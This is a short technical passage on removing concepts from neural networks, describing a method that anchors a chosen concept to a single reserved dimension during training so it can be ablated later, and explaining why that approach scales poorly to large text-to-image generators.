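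All of these methods have to find a concept in a network that was trained without regard to removing it later. *Sparse Concept Anchoring* (2025) avoids the search by tying a concept to a chosen dimension during training, so that ablating this dimension afterwards removes the concept. By the rule for zeroing, the concept's direction then has all its squared length on one neuron, so zeroing that neuron leaves none of it. Other concepts are unaffected as long as their directions have no component on that neuron.

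The work is on a far smaller scale than a text-to-image model, where the approach would face two obstacles. Someone has to choose the concepts before training, so it can't help with a generator that is already trained. The network also can't use a reserved dimension for other concepts. A layer of 1,280 units could reserve a few dozen for concepts that people expect to remove, but it could not give separate dimensions to the thousands of objects and styles that a general image generator can draw.
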